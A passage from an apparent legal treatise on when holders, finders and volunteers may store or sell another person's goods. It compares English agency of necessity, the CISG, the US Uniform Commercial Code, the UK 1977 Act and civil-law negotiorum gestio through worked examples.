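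Nobody would sensibly go through all this for furniture that fetched £15. In practice, the common law left someone like Miklos to keep ordinary household goods indefinitely, or to pay for storage and hope to recover the money. Lister thought this made the law defective and wanted legislation to give every holder, paid or unpaid, a power of sale, whether or not the owner could be found. He was right that the cases left a gap, but that does not mean Miklos should have won. A rule that let her sell after two returned letters would also have covered holders who had made much less effort to find the right address.

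### Do the courts care about the act, or only about the emergency?

One might object that these cases do not distinguish between preserving property and disposing of it. Perhaps courts require an emergency before they let anyone interfere in any way with another person's goods. Butter stuck in a strike is an emergency and a car in a yard is not, which would explain the results without any theory about sales.

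*China Pacific SA v Food Corpn of India (The Winson)* makes this explanation difficult to accept. The salvors were storing wheat in Manila and, like Miklos, were holding the goods without pay. They recovered their storage charges without having to show an emergency. Miklos had no emergency either, but the Court of Appeal held her liable. If anything, the salvors had the weaker excuse for acting without instructions, because their letters had reached the owner's solicitors and hers had been returned.

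The comparison is not exact, because the salvors were claiming their expenses and Miklos was defending herself against a claim for the value of the goods. But if she had paid a warehouse to take the furniture, Sachs could hardly have called that conversion, since the furniture would still have been his and he could have collected it. She could probably also have recovered a reasonable charge on the House of Lords' reasoning.

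A world war had separated the fur dealer from his customer, and few commercial emergencies are as severe. The war excused him from delivering the furs and from asking for instructions, but not for selling them. So a holder may be able to store goods without an emergency, but even an emergency may not be enough to let him sell them.

Someone could still defend the objection by saying that the war was an emergency for the customer but not for the furs. That is a fair description, and it is close to Lynskey's test for the car, which required an emergency that made disposal necessary. But a court applying this test has to ask whether anything short of a sale would have dealt with the danger, so it still has to distinguish storing from selling.

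The objection has more force when the person who acts is not already holding the goods. *Surrey Breakdown v Knight* (Mitchell, 1998), a message to an online group of restitution lawyers, describes a Court of Appeal decision about a stolen car that the thieves had left at the edge of a pond. The owner had no telephone. The police called a garage, which pulled the car out at 4.35 in the morning and later claimed its costs from the owner. Sir Christopher Staughton thought it unsettled whether someone who intervenes on land, rather than at sea, can recover such costs at all. He seemed to accept the view in *Goff & Jones* that the emergency must at least be pressing enough to compel action without the owner's authority. Nothing had compelled the garage to act at that hour, so its claim failed.

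Here a court required a real emergency for a rescue, not just for a sale. According to legalguide.ie's *Types of Agency*, an Irish legal guide, the doctrine similarly covers urgent action to prevent irreparable harm, and circumstances alone will rarely make a stranger into an agent. The contrast between preserving and selling is therefore clearest for people who already have the goods in their care. The consequences still differ for a stranger, though. The garage had to absorb the cost of one night's work, but if it had sold the car to cover that cost, it would probably have owed the owner the car's value.

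## What steps do statutes require before a sale?

At common law, a holder who sells someone else's goods often learns only from a later lawsuit whether the sale was lawful. Statutes and treaties reduce that uncertainty by setting out in advance when a holder may sell, whom the holder must warn and what happens to the money. Most still make storage the first step. But they allow some sales that the judges in the furniture and car cases would not have allowed, and they require some holders to sell.

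### Goods left over from a failed sale

The United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG), a treaty from a 1980 conference in Vienna, governs many sales between businesses in different countries. Articles 85 to 88, which Mazzotta (2004) goes through in order in *Preservation of the Goods*, deal with goods that one party still holds after the sale has gone wrong. Under article 85, the seller must take reasonable steps to preserve the goods if the buyer is late in collecting them, or does not pay when payment and delivery should happen together. Under article 86, a buyer who has received goods and intends to reject them has the same duty. The buyer may also have to take charge of goods that have arrived but that he does not yet hold, if the seller has nobody there to do it and the buyer can do so without paying the price or going to unreasonable trouble or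 expense.

Either party may keep the goods until the other repays the reasonable cost of looking after them. Article 87 allows the holder to store them in a third party's warehouse at the other party's expense, if the expense is reasonable. According to Mazzotta, the holder normally owes the warehouse its charges and then claims them back, as the salvors did with the wheat in Manila. A case digest by UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, cites a tribunal that awarded a seller the cost of storing trucks. Most successful claims of this kind are for costs the seller incurred after the buyer wrongly refused delivery.

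Article 88, set out in CISG-online's *Art. 88 CISG*, provides for two kinds of sale with different conditions. Under its first paragraph, the holder may sell the goods by any appropriate means if the other party has unreasonably delayed collecting them, taking them back, or paying the price or the storage costs. The holder must first give reasonable notice that he intends to sell. Mazzotta calls this a self-help sale and stresses that it is optional, so the holder may keep storing the goods instead.

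The second paragraph covers goods that deteriorate rapidly or would cost an unreasonable amount to keep. The holder must take reasonable measures to sell them, and must give notice only as far as possible. Mazzotta calls this an emergency sale and says a holder who fails to attempt one may owe damages. At common law, a railway company that sold a wagon of softening butter had at most a defence, whereas a holder under the convention can be liable for keeping it.

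Leaving out the notice has different consequences in the two cases, though the convention does not state them. Mazzotta reports the view that a holder who makes a self-help sale without notice breaches a secondary contractual duty and must compensate the other party for any resulting loss. He thinks a complaint about missing notice would rarely succeed after an emergency sale. Some writers also believe that the holder may sell over the other party's objection, leaving that party to sue if the decision was unreasonable.

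### Refused fruit and refused machine parts

Suppose a buyer in Hamburg receives fruit and machine parts from a seller overseas. Each consignment is worth €50,000 as it stands, and the buyer intends to reject both because they do not match the contract. He must first take reasonable steps to preserve them, so he puts the fruit in a cold store and the parts in a dry warehouse.

Even in the cold store, the fruit loses a tenth of its remaining value every day. It will be worth €45,000 tomorrow and about €23,900 in a week. That is rapid deterioration by any interpretation, so the buyer must try to sell. He can email the seller in a few minutes, so he can hardly claim that notice was impossible. The convention does not say how long he should wait for an answer, but a night's delay costs about €5,000. If he has an offer today, he would gain by waiting until tomorrow only if another buyer would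 pay over 11% more for fruit in the same condition, since the fruit will have lost a tenth of its value by then. If the seller replies that a nearby jam factory will take the whole consignment at a good price, the buyer should clearly accept that offer. If the seller does not reply, the buyer should probably sell the next morning.

He sells the fruit for €45,000 after spending €300 on cold storage and €1,700 on a broker. He may keep €2,000 and must account to the seller for €43,000. If he had waited a week for instructions, the fruit would have fetched about €21,000 less, and the seller could have claimed that loss from him.

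The machine parts do not deteriorate, and storing them costs €100 a month, or 2.4% of their value a year, so the buyer has no duty to sell. He also has no right to sell yet, even at an excellent price, because the seller has not delayed. He should tell the seller that the parts are waiting. If the seller then takes unreasonably long, in the circumstances, to arrange their return, the buyer can give notice that he will sell them. The seller can still collect the parts and pay the storage bill.

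A holder can be required to try to sell even durable goods when storage is expensive. If the parts were scrap castings worth €2,000 and the warehouse charged €400 a month, five months' storage would cost as much as the parts were worth, and the buyer would have to try to sell them well before then. Mazzotta cites a 1991 Chinese arbitration in which storage had cost nearly as much as the contract price. The tribunal held that the expense was unreasonable and noted that the long storage had made the goods decompose. A holder who keeps storing the goods can therefore lose both the owner's property and the right to reimbursement.

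### American buyers and warehouses

The Uniform Commercial Code is a model law that American states have enacted with local variations. Section 2-603, in the New York State Senate's *Merchant Buyer's Duties as to Rightfully Rejected Goods* (2014), applies to a merchant who has rightfully rejected goods when the seller has no agent or place of business in that market. The merchant must follow the seller's reasonable instructions. If none come, he must make reasonable efforts to sell goods that are perishable or likely to lose value quickly. This seems wider than the convention's rule, because "deterioration" more naturally describes rot than a falling market. A merchant holding next year's calendars in December would probably have to sell them under the American rule, although the calendars would last for decades.

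The seller's instructions come before any sale, as they should have with the tomatoes at Weymouth. But the merchant need not follow an instruction, such as to store the goods, if the seller will not promise on demand to cover the expense.

The merchant may recover his reasonable expenses. If these include no selling commission, he may also take the commission usual in the trade or, where there is none, a reasonable sum of up to 10% of the gross proceeds, which is $4,500 on a $45,000 sale. The convention does not provide for a commission, so a buyer who spends two days finding a purchaser for the fruit may have trouble charging for his own time.

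The official comment, reproduced in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, explains that the drafters turned a right to sell under the case law into a duty. They therefore held the merchant only to good faith in judging whether the threat was serious enough, whether he had waited long enough, and where and how to sell. The ordinary law of conversion is much stricter, since an honest auctioneer can be liable for the full value of what he sells. It would be unfair to make a merchant liable for failing to sell and also for selling honestly but a day too soon.

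Section 2-604 covers rejected goods that are not in such danger. If the seller gives no instructions within a reasonable time after hearing of the rejection, the buyer may store the goods, send them back or resell them for the seller's account. The section's text in the New York State Senate's *Buyer's Options as to Salvage of Rightfully Rejected Goods* (2014) does not rank storage above sale or itself require a separate warning before a sale. The comment printed by the D.C. Council calls these choices "pure options", meant partly to reduce the amount at stake in the dispute.

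Under section 2-604, the buyer of the machine parts could sell them sooner than under the convention, which is hard to reconcile with a strict preference for preservation. This is probably because the seller wanted money for the parts from the beginning. The seller also knows that the buyer has refused them, and he can stop the sale by sending an instruction. A rule this generous to the holder would be much harder to defend if the goods were somebody's household furniture.

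The New York State Senate's *Termination of Storage at Warehouse's Option* sets out a separate procedure for warehouses, section 7-206. When the agreed storage period ends, the warehouse may give notice to the customer, and to anyone else it knows to claim an interest, demanding payment and removal of the goods. If the parties fixed no period, the notice must allow at least 30 days. If the goods are still there after the deadline, the warehouse may sell them under another section on enforcing its lien. It may shorten the deadline if it believes in good faith that, before the usual procedure could finish, the goods will deteriorate or become worth less than its charges. Even then, it must advertise or post the sale once, wait at least a week, and hold the sale in public.

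The quickest procedure applies to goods that turn out to be dangerous. If drums of chemicals start leaking, and the warehouse had no notice of the hazard when it took them in, it may sell them publicly or privately without advertising, after reasonable notification to everyone known to have a claim. If a reasonable effort to sell them fails, the warehouse may dispose of them in any lawful way, including destruction, without liability.

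### Uncollected goods in England

Lister's proposal for a general power of sale came close to what the UK Parliament enacted in the *Torts (Interference with Goods) Act 1977*, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Section 12 lets a holder, paid or unpaid, sell goods even if they are not perishable or in danger. The holder must be reasonably satisfied that the person who left the goods owns them. That person must also have failed in a duty to collect them, or the holder must be unable to find him to give the notice that would impose that duty.

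A watchmaker who has finished a £40 repair can use the procedure if the customer never comes back. She writes to tell him that the watch is ready, where it is and what he owes. She must also tell him that she intends to sell it and give a date. She may put both notices in one letter if she sends it by registered post or recorded delivery. Under Schedule 1 of the Act, the customer must have a reasonable opportunity to collect the watch, and this must be at least three months if he owed money before she gave notice. If she cannot trace him after taking reasonable steps, she may sell the watch without notice.

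Oddly, a customer whose address is known gets three months, while one who has disappeared has no fixed period. Presumably the drafters saw little use in a waiting period after a warning that nobody received. Requiring notice even when the owner is missing could be worse. In *Bailees — Power of Sale — Liens*, Lister describes a New Brunswick statute under which an unpaid holder had to give notice twice, once to gain a lien and again before asking a judge for permission to sell. A judge could excuse the first notice if the owner had vanished, but the statute did not provide for excusing the second. On Lister's reading, the holder could then keep the goods forever but never sell them.

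Miklos would have had a much better case under the 1977 Act. She was storing the furniture for Sachs and could have given him notice to collect it. It is debatable whether two returned letters and some telephone calls were reasonable steps to reach him, since she might also have asked the bank manager to forward a letter. If they were enough, she would have owed Sachs the proceeds of a properly conducted sale, less its costs, rather than damages for conversion.

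The Act is less useful for perishable goods because it has no faster procedure for them. A carrier owed freight on a load of butter would have to give a known owner three months' notice before selling it. At the rate the Hamburg fruit lost value, a €50,000 load would be worth about €4 by then. The carrier would presumably have to rely on common-law necessity or get a court order.

A dispute over the bill also stops the holder from selling on her own authority. The railway company could not have used section 12 to sell Swaffield's horse while he was contesting its charges. It could have applied to a court under section 13, which allows the court to authorise a sale despite such a dispute or a lack of notice. The court's decision is conclusive against the person who left the goods, subject to appeal.

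### A finder's duty to hold an auction

German law extends the duty to sell to people who have no contract with the owner. A person who picks up a lost thing must notify its owner or, if she cannot identify or locate the owner, the competent authority. Section 966 of the German Civil Code, translated in *Subtitle 6. Finding*, requires her to keep the thing safe, but if it may spoil or would be disproportionately expensive to keep, she must have it publicly auctioned. She must notify the authority before the auction, and the proceeds take the place of the thing.

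Someone who finds a crate of strawberries on a country road therefore cannot leave them to rot in her garage until the owner calls. But she is liable only for intent and gross negligence, and she can recover expenses she could reasonably regard as necessary. She may also hand the item or the auction proceeds to the authority.

The Swiss rule, quoted in Lawbrary's *Swiss Civil Code* (2021), applies under the same conditions but permits a sale rather than requiring one. A find that is expensive to maintain or likely to deteriorate rapidly may be sold at public auction, but only with the authority's prior permission. Requiring permission gives better protection against a hasty or dishonest finder, but it takes time, and the delay matters far more for strawberries than for a stray horse.

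The main rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Who sells, and when | Notice | Manner of sale | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN convention, art. 88(1) | Buyer or seller holding the goods *may* sell after the other's unreasonable delay | Reasonable notice | Any appropriate means | Holder keeps expenses, accounts for the rest |
| UN convention, art. 88(2) | The same holder *must* try to sell if goods deteriorate rapidly or cost too much to keep | If possible | Reasonable measures | Same |
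| US code, 2-603 | Merchant buyer *must* try to sell perishable or fast-falling goods if the seller, who has no local agent, gives no instructions | Seller's instructions come first | Reasonable efforts, in good faith | Buyer recovers expenses and a commission |
| US code, 2-604 | Buyer *may* sell other rejected goods if no instructions come | Notice of rejection, then a reasonable time | Resale for the seller's account | Buyer recovers expenses and a commission |
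| US code, 7-206 | Warehouse *may* sell when storage ends, or sooner if goods are failing or dangerous | 30 days if no period was fixed; less if urgent | Public sale for failing goods; private allowed for dangerous ones | Warehouse takes its charges, holds the rest |
| *Torts (Interference with Goods) Act 1977* | Any holder *may* sell uncollected goods | Reasonable time, or three months if money is due; none if the owner is untraceable | Best method reasonably available | Holder accounts, less costs |
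| German code, 966 | Finder *must* auction finds that may spoil or cost too much to keep | To the authority, beforehand | Public auction | Money replaces the thing |

Every duty to sell in the table depends on the goods losing value or costing too much to keep. The powers to sell are broader. They also cover a warehouse that wants its space back and a watchmaker with an unpaid bill, even though both would be selling for their own benefit, which defeated Miklos at common law. In most cases, the statutes require the seller to give the owner time to prevent the sale.

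### What the owner keeps

An owner who receives a notice can usually prevent the sale by collecting the goods, and a New York warehouse must hand them over on due demand at any time before the sale. In German law, according to *Division 8. Pledge of movable things and over rights*, a lender holding goods pledged as security for a debt must warn the owner if they may spoil, unless that is impracticable. The owner can then ask for the goods back by offering other security, though a guarantor alone is not enough.

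Legislators require shorter notice as the danger grows, but even an urgent sale can require some notice. German public authorities and transport operators must normally advertise lost property and wait for a deadline to pass before auctioning it. They can skip both steps for things that may spoil, such as food in a lost hamper. The owner then loses the chance to stop the sale but can still claim the proceeds. Unclaimed proceeds pass to the authority or operator only after three years, and if the property was not advertised before the auction, the three years start only after a later advertisement has called on owners to come forward.

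Rules on the manner of sale protect the amount the owner receives. A public auction makes it harder for a holder to sell cheaply to a friend, though an auction arranged in a hurry may attract few bidders. The UK Act calculates what the holder owes as if she had used the best method of sale reasonably available. If the watchmaker sells the watch to a market trader for £90 when a dealer would readily have paid £150, she owes the customer £150, less the costs of sale and, if she gave notice, the £40 repair bill. Section 12 does not provide for deducting the repair bill when the customer could not be traced, but a court authorising a sale under section 13 may allow it.

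The owner also needs to be able to recover the proceeds. The UN convention requires the holder to "account" for the balance, so if the holder goes bankrupt, the other party may have only an ordinary claim against it. Under the German rule, the proceeds replace the thing sold. This suggests a stronger right, since whoever owned the strawberries should own the money, at least while the finder keeps it separate. An English court can give similar protection by ordering the holder to pay the net proceeds into court to the owner's credit.

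A buyer under section 12 gets good title against the person who left the goods but not against anyone else. If the customer had borrowed the watch from his aunt, she could still claim it, because nobody gave her notice and she had no opportunity to collect it. This is true even if the holder reasonably believed that the customer owned the watch.

These safeguards work best for goods that the owner meant to sell anyway. The fruit seller loses the choice of customer and perhaps some of the price. If a trunk of family letters were auctioned, the owner would lose nearly everything that mattered to her, and the sale might raise nothing. The German code has a rule for things that have value only to their owner, but it concerns the finder's reward, which is then whatever seems just. Section 966 does not treat such things separately, so a finder who wanted to go on storing the letters despite heavy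 costs would have to argue that their value to the owner made those costs proportionate.

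## What may a volunteer do under civil-law systems?

Besides rules for finders, like the finder of the strawberries, civil-law systems have a general rule for people who step into another's affairs unasked. Lawyers still call it by its Roman name, *negotiorum gestio*, and in English it is usually called *benevolent intervention*. In most of these systems, the passer-by who nailed a tarpaulin over an absent owner's roof could recover what she paid for it, which she could not do in England. She could sometimes sell the owner's property too, because the rule depends on whether an act was useful and whether the owner would have wanted it, not on what kind of act it was. Legislators in France and Quebec have sorted acts into kinds, but mainly for guardians and other administrators.

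### Roman origins

*Negotiorum Gestio As a Source of Obligation* (Sayın, 2023) gives two reasons why negotiorum gestio was used so often in the Roman Republic. Aristocrats held an ideal of duty to friends and family, and Roman law had no direct agency, so a man going abroad could not simply appoint someone to make contracts in his name. According to *Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)* (Jansen, 2012), the core cases were managing another's property, repairing his dilapidated house and going to court for him. At first, the law was mainly concerned with the absent man's claims against the manager for whatever he had collected and any damage he had done. The manager's claim for expenses came later.

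In Roman law, a volunteer's claim for expenses did not depend on success. The jurist Ulpian, in a passage preserved in Justinian's *Digest*, held that someone who props up a building or nurses a sick slave can recover the cost even if the building later burns down or the slave dies. An earlier jurist, Proculus, had objected that the owner might have given up the building because he could not afford to repair it. The jurist Celsus replied that anyone who takes on work the owner does not need, or that will burden him, has not acted usefully and so has no claim.

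In *Falcke*, Lord Justice Bowen had much the same worry as Proculus, but he responded by refusing repayment, whereas Celsus defined usefulness from the particular owner's point of view.

Later European lawyers extended the institution to many claims for the return of a benefit, because Roman law had no general action for unjust enrichment. Jansen explains that, from the 18th century, natural-law writers recast it as a fictitious contract based on the principal's presumed consent. This made emergency help the standard example, since people more readily accept interference that prevents harm than interference that is merely useful.

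Jansen reports that most actual lawsuits concern who should bear a cost, as when a public authority has put out a fire or someone has worked under a void contract. Shiobara (塩原, 2019) reviewed 75 Japanese cases in *事務管理における「他人のためにする意思」要件の意義（2）*, a study of the requirement that the volunteer intend to act for another. None involved the kind of emergency rescue of life or property that is common in textbooks. They concerned matters such as performing someone else's obligation, looking after an inheritance and managing a block of flats. An emergency therefore cannot be a general condition of the institution, though it is one for agency of necessity.

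### The volunteer's duties

Section 677 of the German Civil Code requires the volunteer to manage the affair as the principal's interest demands, with regard to the principal's actual or presumed will. Presumed will means what the principal would have decided if asked. Under section 681, the volunteer must tell the principal as soon as she can that she has taken on the affair, then wait for a decision unless waiting would be dangerous. She must also report on what she has done and hand over anything she has received. Louisiana's civil code imposes a similar duty to give notice and await directions except in immediate danger. So the passer-by may nail down the tarpaulin tonight, but she should telephone the owner before letting a roofer start on new tiles.

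Articles 1301 to 1301-5 of the French Civil Code, in their present form since 2016, give the volunteer all the obligations of an appointed agent. She must take the care of a reasonable person and continue until the principal or his successor can take over. Korean law also forbids her to abandon the affair once she has begun, according to Korea University's lecture notes *Negotiorum Gestio*.

This duty to continue protects the principal from the harm a half-finished job can do, though it may seem hard on someone who owed the principal nothing to begin with. A neighbour who strips a damaged roof and then loses interest leaves the house worse off than if she had stayed at home. Other neighbours may also have held back because she seemed to be dealing with it.

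Under section 678 of the German code, a volunteer who should have realised that the principal would not want her to step in must pay for the resulting damage, even if she did the work carefully. The Korean rule is similar. But if she is trying to avert an imminent danger to the principal, both codes hold her liable only for gross negligence or worse. If she drops a vase while carrying it out of a burning house, she will probably not have to pay for it. A French judge may reduce the damages according to the circumstances.

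Jansen points out that most European systems have traditionally given the principal's claims a wider scope than the volunteer's. Someone who manages another's property for his own profit must account for what he gained, but may have no claim for his costs. If the law required a good motive to impose this duty, the principal would have less protection against a selfish meddler than against a friend. Some German and French writers wanted to allow either party's claims only if the intervention was justified, which Jansen thinks would leave unacceptable gaps.

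Article 1301 of the current French Civil Code covers only someone who manages another's affair knowingly and usefully, either without the owner's knowledge or without his opposition. An owner whose neighbour felled his trees despite his protests would therefore have to rely on the general law of civil liability.

### Usefulness and presumed will

The codes differ more in their tests for the volunteer's claim to expenses. Under section 683 of the German code, taking on the affair must match both the principal's interest and his actual or presumed will. If it does, the volunteer can recover the expenses she could reasonably regard as necessary, as an appointed agent could. If it does not, the principal usually owes her only what he has gained, under the rules on unjust enrichment. However, the principal's objection does not defeat her claim if she performs a duty of his that the public interest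 requires him to perform on time, or his statutory duty to support someone.

If a volunteer usefully manages another person's affair, the French code requires that person to honour the commitments she made in his interest, repay her expenses with interest and compensate her for loss she suffered. Article 2292 of the Louisiana Civil Code requires the volunteer to act to protect the owner's interests "in the reasonable belief that the owner would approve" if he knew the circumstances.

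These tests can lead to different results when the volunteer makes an honest mistake. Suppose a neighbour mends the roof of an absent man's shed after a storm, not knowing that he has hired a firm to demolish it. In Germany her claim for expenses would probably fail, because the owner wanted the shed gone and has gained nothing he would have to pay for. In Louisiana she would have a better claim, because she reasonably thought he would approve.

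Jansen argues that a volunteer should not be reimbursed on the basis of a careful but mistaken view of the principal's interests, and says the law of *negotiorum gestio* has never allowed reimbursement on that basis. Louisiana's wording seems to come closer to allowing it than he acknowledges. His position fits better with Celsus's answer to Proculus, since a new roof on a condemned shed is of no use to its owner.

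The *Draft Common Frame of Reference* (DCFR), a set of model rules that European academics published in 2009 and no legislature has enacted, imposes the strongest duty to ask. Book V covers a person who acts with the predominant intention of benefiting another and has a reasonable ground for acting. She has no such ground if she passed up a reasonable opportunity to discover the principal's wishes, or if she should have known that he would object. In Germany, a volunteer who fails to notify the principal breaches a duty and may owe damages, whereas under the DCFR a volunteer who could have asked but did not generally loses her claim altogether, unless the principal approves the act afterwards.

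After starting to act, a volunteer must still inform the principal and seek his consent to further acts, so far as it is possible and reasonable. If a leak starts while a homeowner is on a flight, a neighbour would have good grounds for turning off the water at once, but much weaker grounds for choosing him a new bathroom the next day, when he has landed and is answering his phone.

Jansen objected that an earlier version of these rules, published in 2006, was modelled on rescues and followed the theory of justified intervention, which no European system had fully adopted. He concluded that the rules neither described European law fairly nor made a convincing proposal for reform. His point about rescues is a good one, given what people actually litigate. But the duty to ask suits ordinary cases particularly well, because a person who manages a block of flats for two years has many chances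 to find out what its owners want.

A volunteer's claim may also fail if she did not originally intend to seek repayment. Korea University's notes give the example of volunteers who clean a polluted coast after an oil spill and later ask for their costs. If they came intending to work at their own expense, their work was a gift. Courts have also hesitated to award volunteers pay for their time. Jansen reports that many European courts began to award professionals some pay in the 20th century. French and German judges became stricter again after claims for unwanted medical services and for unrequested searches for a dead person's heirs.

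### Selling for someone else

None of these general provisions excludes a sale. Article 1301 of the French code refers to both legal and physical acts. Marasinghe's *The Place of Negotiorum Gestio in English Law* quotes a Quebec author whose examples range from stopping a runaway horse to paying another's debt or administering his property for him. Jansen notes that lawyers have discussed the resale of goods that the first buyer would not accept.

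Suppose a cherry grower is unconscious in hospital when his crop ripens. A neighbour pays pickers €1,500 and sells the cherries to his usual wholesaler for €6,000. The sale was in his interest because the fruit would otherwise have rotted, and his presumed will is easy to establish because he grows cherries to sell. She owes him the €6,000 and can claim back her €1,500. She could still have claimed the €1,500 under Ulpian's rule if hail had destroyed the picked cherries before delivery.

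The same neighbour could not justify selling the grower's only painting, even if a dealer offered twice its usual price. She has no reason to think he would prefer the money, and the painting will still be there when he wakes up. The grower's presumed will can also count against selling perishable goods. If she knows he promised the crop to a local school, she should give the cherries to the school, although he would make no money from them.

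These rules do not settle whether the neighbour can bind the grower to a contract with the wholesaler. In German law, her right to act as a volunteer does not give her power to contract in his name, so a contract she made that way would bind him only if he ratified it. Jansen notes that some systems in the French tradition have recognised such a power since the 19th century. Where the neighbour lacks this power, the wholesaler may have to claim from her, and she then has to claim from the grower.

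Article 3:106 in Book V of the DCFR lets the volunteer act as the principal's representative as far as this may reasonably be expected to benefit the principal. This covers sales as well as storage contracts. The only special restriction is that a one-sided act, such as giving notice to end a contract, has no effect if the recipient rejects it without undue delay. A landlord who receives notice from a tenant's neighbour can therefore reject it without having to guess whether the tenant would have wanted to leave. Someone who buys a grower's cherries from a volunteer has less protection. As under agency of necessity, the buyer's contract with the grower may depend on facts about the grower's interests that the buyer cannot easily check.

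The Louisiana Supreme Court considered a more contentious kind of sale in 2024. A regulator there can combine neighbouring tracts into a single drilling unit under one operator. If landowners who have not leased their mineral rights do not arrange to sell their share of the oil and gas, the operator may sell it under a statute and must pay them their part of the proceeds within 180 days. BPX, an operator, paid the owners but deducted costs such as transporting, treating and marketing the product, which it claimed as a volunteer's expenses.

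Justice Griffin (2024), in *James Self Wilma Self v. Bpx Operating Company*, rejected that argument for the majority. The code defines a volunteer as someone who acts "without authority", and the statute had given BPX authority to sell. Chief Justice Weimer dissented. He thought the operator was still acting voluntarily because it was permitted to sell but not required to. Since the 1990s, courts of appeal had treated operators who sold this way as volunteers.

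The majority's reading fits the words of the code, but it might make it easier for an operator without statutory permission to recover its costs than for one with permission. On either view, the difficulty was the operator's authority, not the sale itself. Most of the owners presumably had no use for a share of raw gas, so they could hardly have objected to a sale as such.

In Korean Supreme Court case 97Da58507, police seized peanuts from a suspect and sold them before they could spoil. The suspect turned out to be innocent. According to Korea University, the sale was against his wishes, so the police had no ordinary volunteer's claim, but they could recover the expenses of the sale to the extent that these had benefited him.

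If the police spent 600,000 won on a sale that raised 10 million, and the peanuts would otherwise have been worthless, the police could presumably deduct the whole 600,000. If the sale raised only 400,000, they could recover no more than that.

The case shows that an owner does not necessarily want his goods sold just because they are perishable. A man who denies the charges against him may well want his peanuts back so that he can sell them to his own customers. The railway made a similar mistake with the tomatoes at Weymouth when it decided for an owner it could have asked. The Korean decision concerned expenses, so it does not establish that the police would have owed the suspect damages for selling the peanuts. Under Korean law, a volunteer who acts to avert imminent danger to property is liable only for gross negligence or bad faith, and peanuts about to spoil are probably in such danger.

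### Codes that classify the acts

A French decree of 22 December 2008 sorts the acts of people who manage the property of minors and adults under legal protection into three kinds. A conservatory act safeguards the property, or saves it from imminent danger or inevitable loss of value, without compromising any of the owner's powers over it. An act of administration uses or develops the property without abnormal risk. An act of disposition makes an important change to what the person owns, significantly reduces its capital value or lastingly alters the owner's powers. A guardian may perform the first two kinds alone, but needs permission from a family council or a judge for a disposition. The permission also sets the terms and, where relevant, the price.

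The decree therefore classifies an act by its effect on the whole estate. Its annexes treat the sale of everyday or low-value movables as administration and the sale of valuable ones as disposition. A guardian can sell an old armchair on her own authority but needs permission to sell an antique one. The decree's meaning of disposition is narrower than the ordinary one, which includes any sale.

A sale of perishables is hard to place in this scheme. Selling a crate of strawberries saves their value, which would otherwise be lost, but the owner can no longer eat them, so the sale does not quite fit the definition of a conservatory act. It is probably an act of administration, because the amount is small.

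Under French law, an heir who has not decided whether to accept an inheritance risks accepting it by behaving like an owner. Article 784 of the Civil Code lists certain "purely conservatory" acts, which preserve the estate without accepting it. Selling perishable goods is one of them, provided the heir can show that the money went towards urgent debts, such as funeral costs, or is on deposit.

Quebec's Civil Code has a similar exception for *simple administration*. The administrator must do what is necessary to preserve the property or useful to maintain its ordinary use. He may sell property to pay debts, maintain its ordinary use or preserve its value only with the beneficiary's authorisation, or a court's if the beneficiary cannot give it. Under article 1305, he may sell without authorisation anything perishable or likely to lose value rapidly.

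This classification also affects volunteers, because article 1484 gives them the general obligations of a simple administrator as far as the circumstances allow. A Quebec neighbour could therefore sell the cherries without asking anybody, but she should ask a court before selling the grower's spare tractor, even if he no longer needed it and was paying to store it. In France, she would have to convince a judge afterwards that the sale had been useful. The Quebec rule makes the limit clearer beforehand, though a court application may not be worth the trouble for an old tractor.

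### Does English law have the same institution?

Most English lawyers would say that English law does not recognise the civil-law institution of *negotiorum gestio*, and *Falcke* is their main evidence. Marasinghe argued in 1976 that English judges had always recognised it under one heading or another. His best examples are about funerals. In *Jenkins v Tucker* (1788), a woman died in England while her husband was in Jamaica, and her father recovered the cost of her funeral from the husband, who had neither requested nor agreed to it. In *Shallcross v Wright*, a man who had lodged the deceased in his house recovered the costs of the burial and of fumigating the house.

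The funeral cases show that a volunteer can sometimes recover for performing another's urgent duty, but they do not establish a general right to repayment for useful help. The husband was legally bound to bury his wife, and an executor has the same duty towards the person whose estate he administers, so the volunteers were performing someone else's obligation. The lender in *Falcke*, by contrast, had no obligation to pay the insurance premiums.

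In *Negotiorum Gestio and the Common Law* (1988), Aitken identified four situations in which English law repaid volunteers: burials, salvage at sea, shipmasters' emergency contracts, and the acceptance of a bill of exchange (a written order to pay money) to protect another person's credit. Church courts had handled burials and the Court of Admiralty had handled the other three, and lawyers trained in Roman law dominated both. Aitken concluded that the four situations were relics of those courts with no common principle behind them, so new categories could not arise and agency of necessity could not grow.

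*The Goring*, a dispute of the late 1980s, supports him. Rescuers had helped a vessel in non-tidal waters, beyond the old Admiralty jurisdiction. A divided Court of Appeal held that the location alone ruled out a salvage award, and the House of Lords upheld the decision. There seems to be no better reason than history for rewarding a rescue in an estuary but not one further up the same river.

But later judges may extend a rule beyond its origins. A year after Aitken's article appeared, Lord Goff cited the Roman institution of *negotiorum gestio* in a medical case, which did not involve ships or bills of exchange. In *Negotiorum Gestio*, Sheehan (2006) argues that English law does recognise the institution, in a form very different from Germany's but similar to some other civil-law versions. In his account, the volunteer can recover her expenses and any losses from helping, and has a defence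 to intentional wrongs such as trespass, but remains liable for negligence.

Sheehan's argument is strongest on the defence, which matches Lord Goff's principle. The claim to expenses is more doubtful for anyone who was not already holding the goods, because the Court of Appeal left that point open in the case about the car in the pond.

A volunteer who sold something would be in a worse position. An English neighbour who sold the hospitalised grower's cherries would have to plead agency of necessity to escape liability for conversion. Even if the fruit was ripe, the owner was unconscious and the buyer was his usual wholesaler, she would be asking a court to extend the doctrine to a stranger, because she had no previous contract with him.

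## Does the law require the least drastic act, and why?

An English neighbour who sold the hospitalised grower's cherries would have to persuade a court that the sale was necessary. That can be a very high standard. Suppose a factory twenty miles away would have frozen the fruit for a small fee, but neither she nor the wholesaler had heard of it. She loses if "necessary" means that nothing milder could have saved the fruit, but she probably wins if it means that a sensible person in her position would have sold.

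Under a *strict rule*, a person may do only the mildest thing that would work, which usually leaves her one option. Under a *reasonableness rule*, she may do anything a prudent person might have done with the same information. That may include several acts, and she is excused for a sensible mistake.

The cases on sales of durable goods seem to support a strict rule, but the claims for storage charges do not fit it. The fur dealer lost because he could have kept the furs cheaply in cold storage, and the innkeeper lost because no emergency had forced him to dispose of the car. The railway company, however, recovered four months of livery bills for Swaffield's horse, although it could have taken the horse to his farm much sooner and for less money.

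A strict rule also needs a measure of how drastic an act is. Size and expense don't work, as the salvaged wheat showed, so the measure has to be how much the act reduces what the owner can still decide. Judges rarely say this and usually ask whether the person behaved reasonably.

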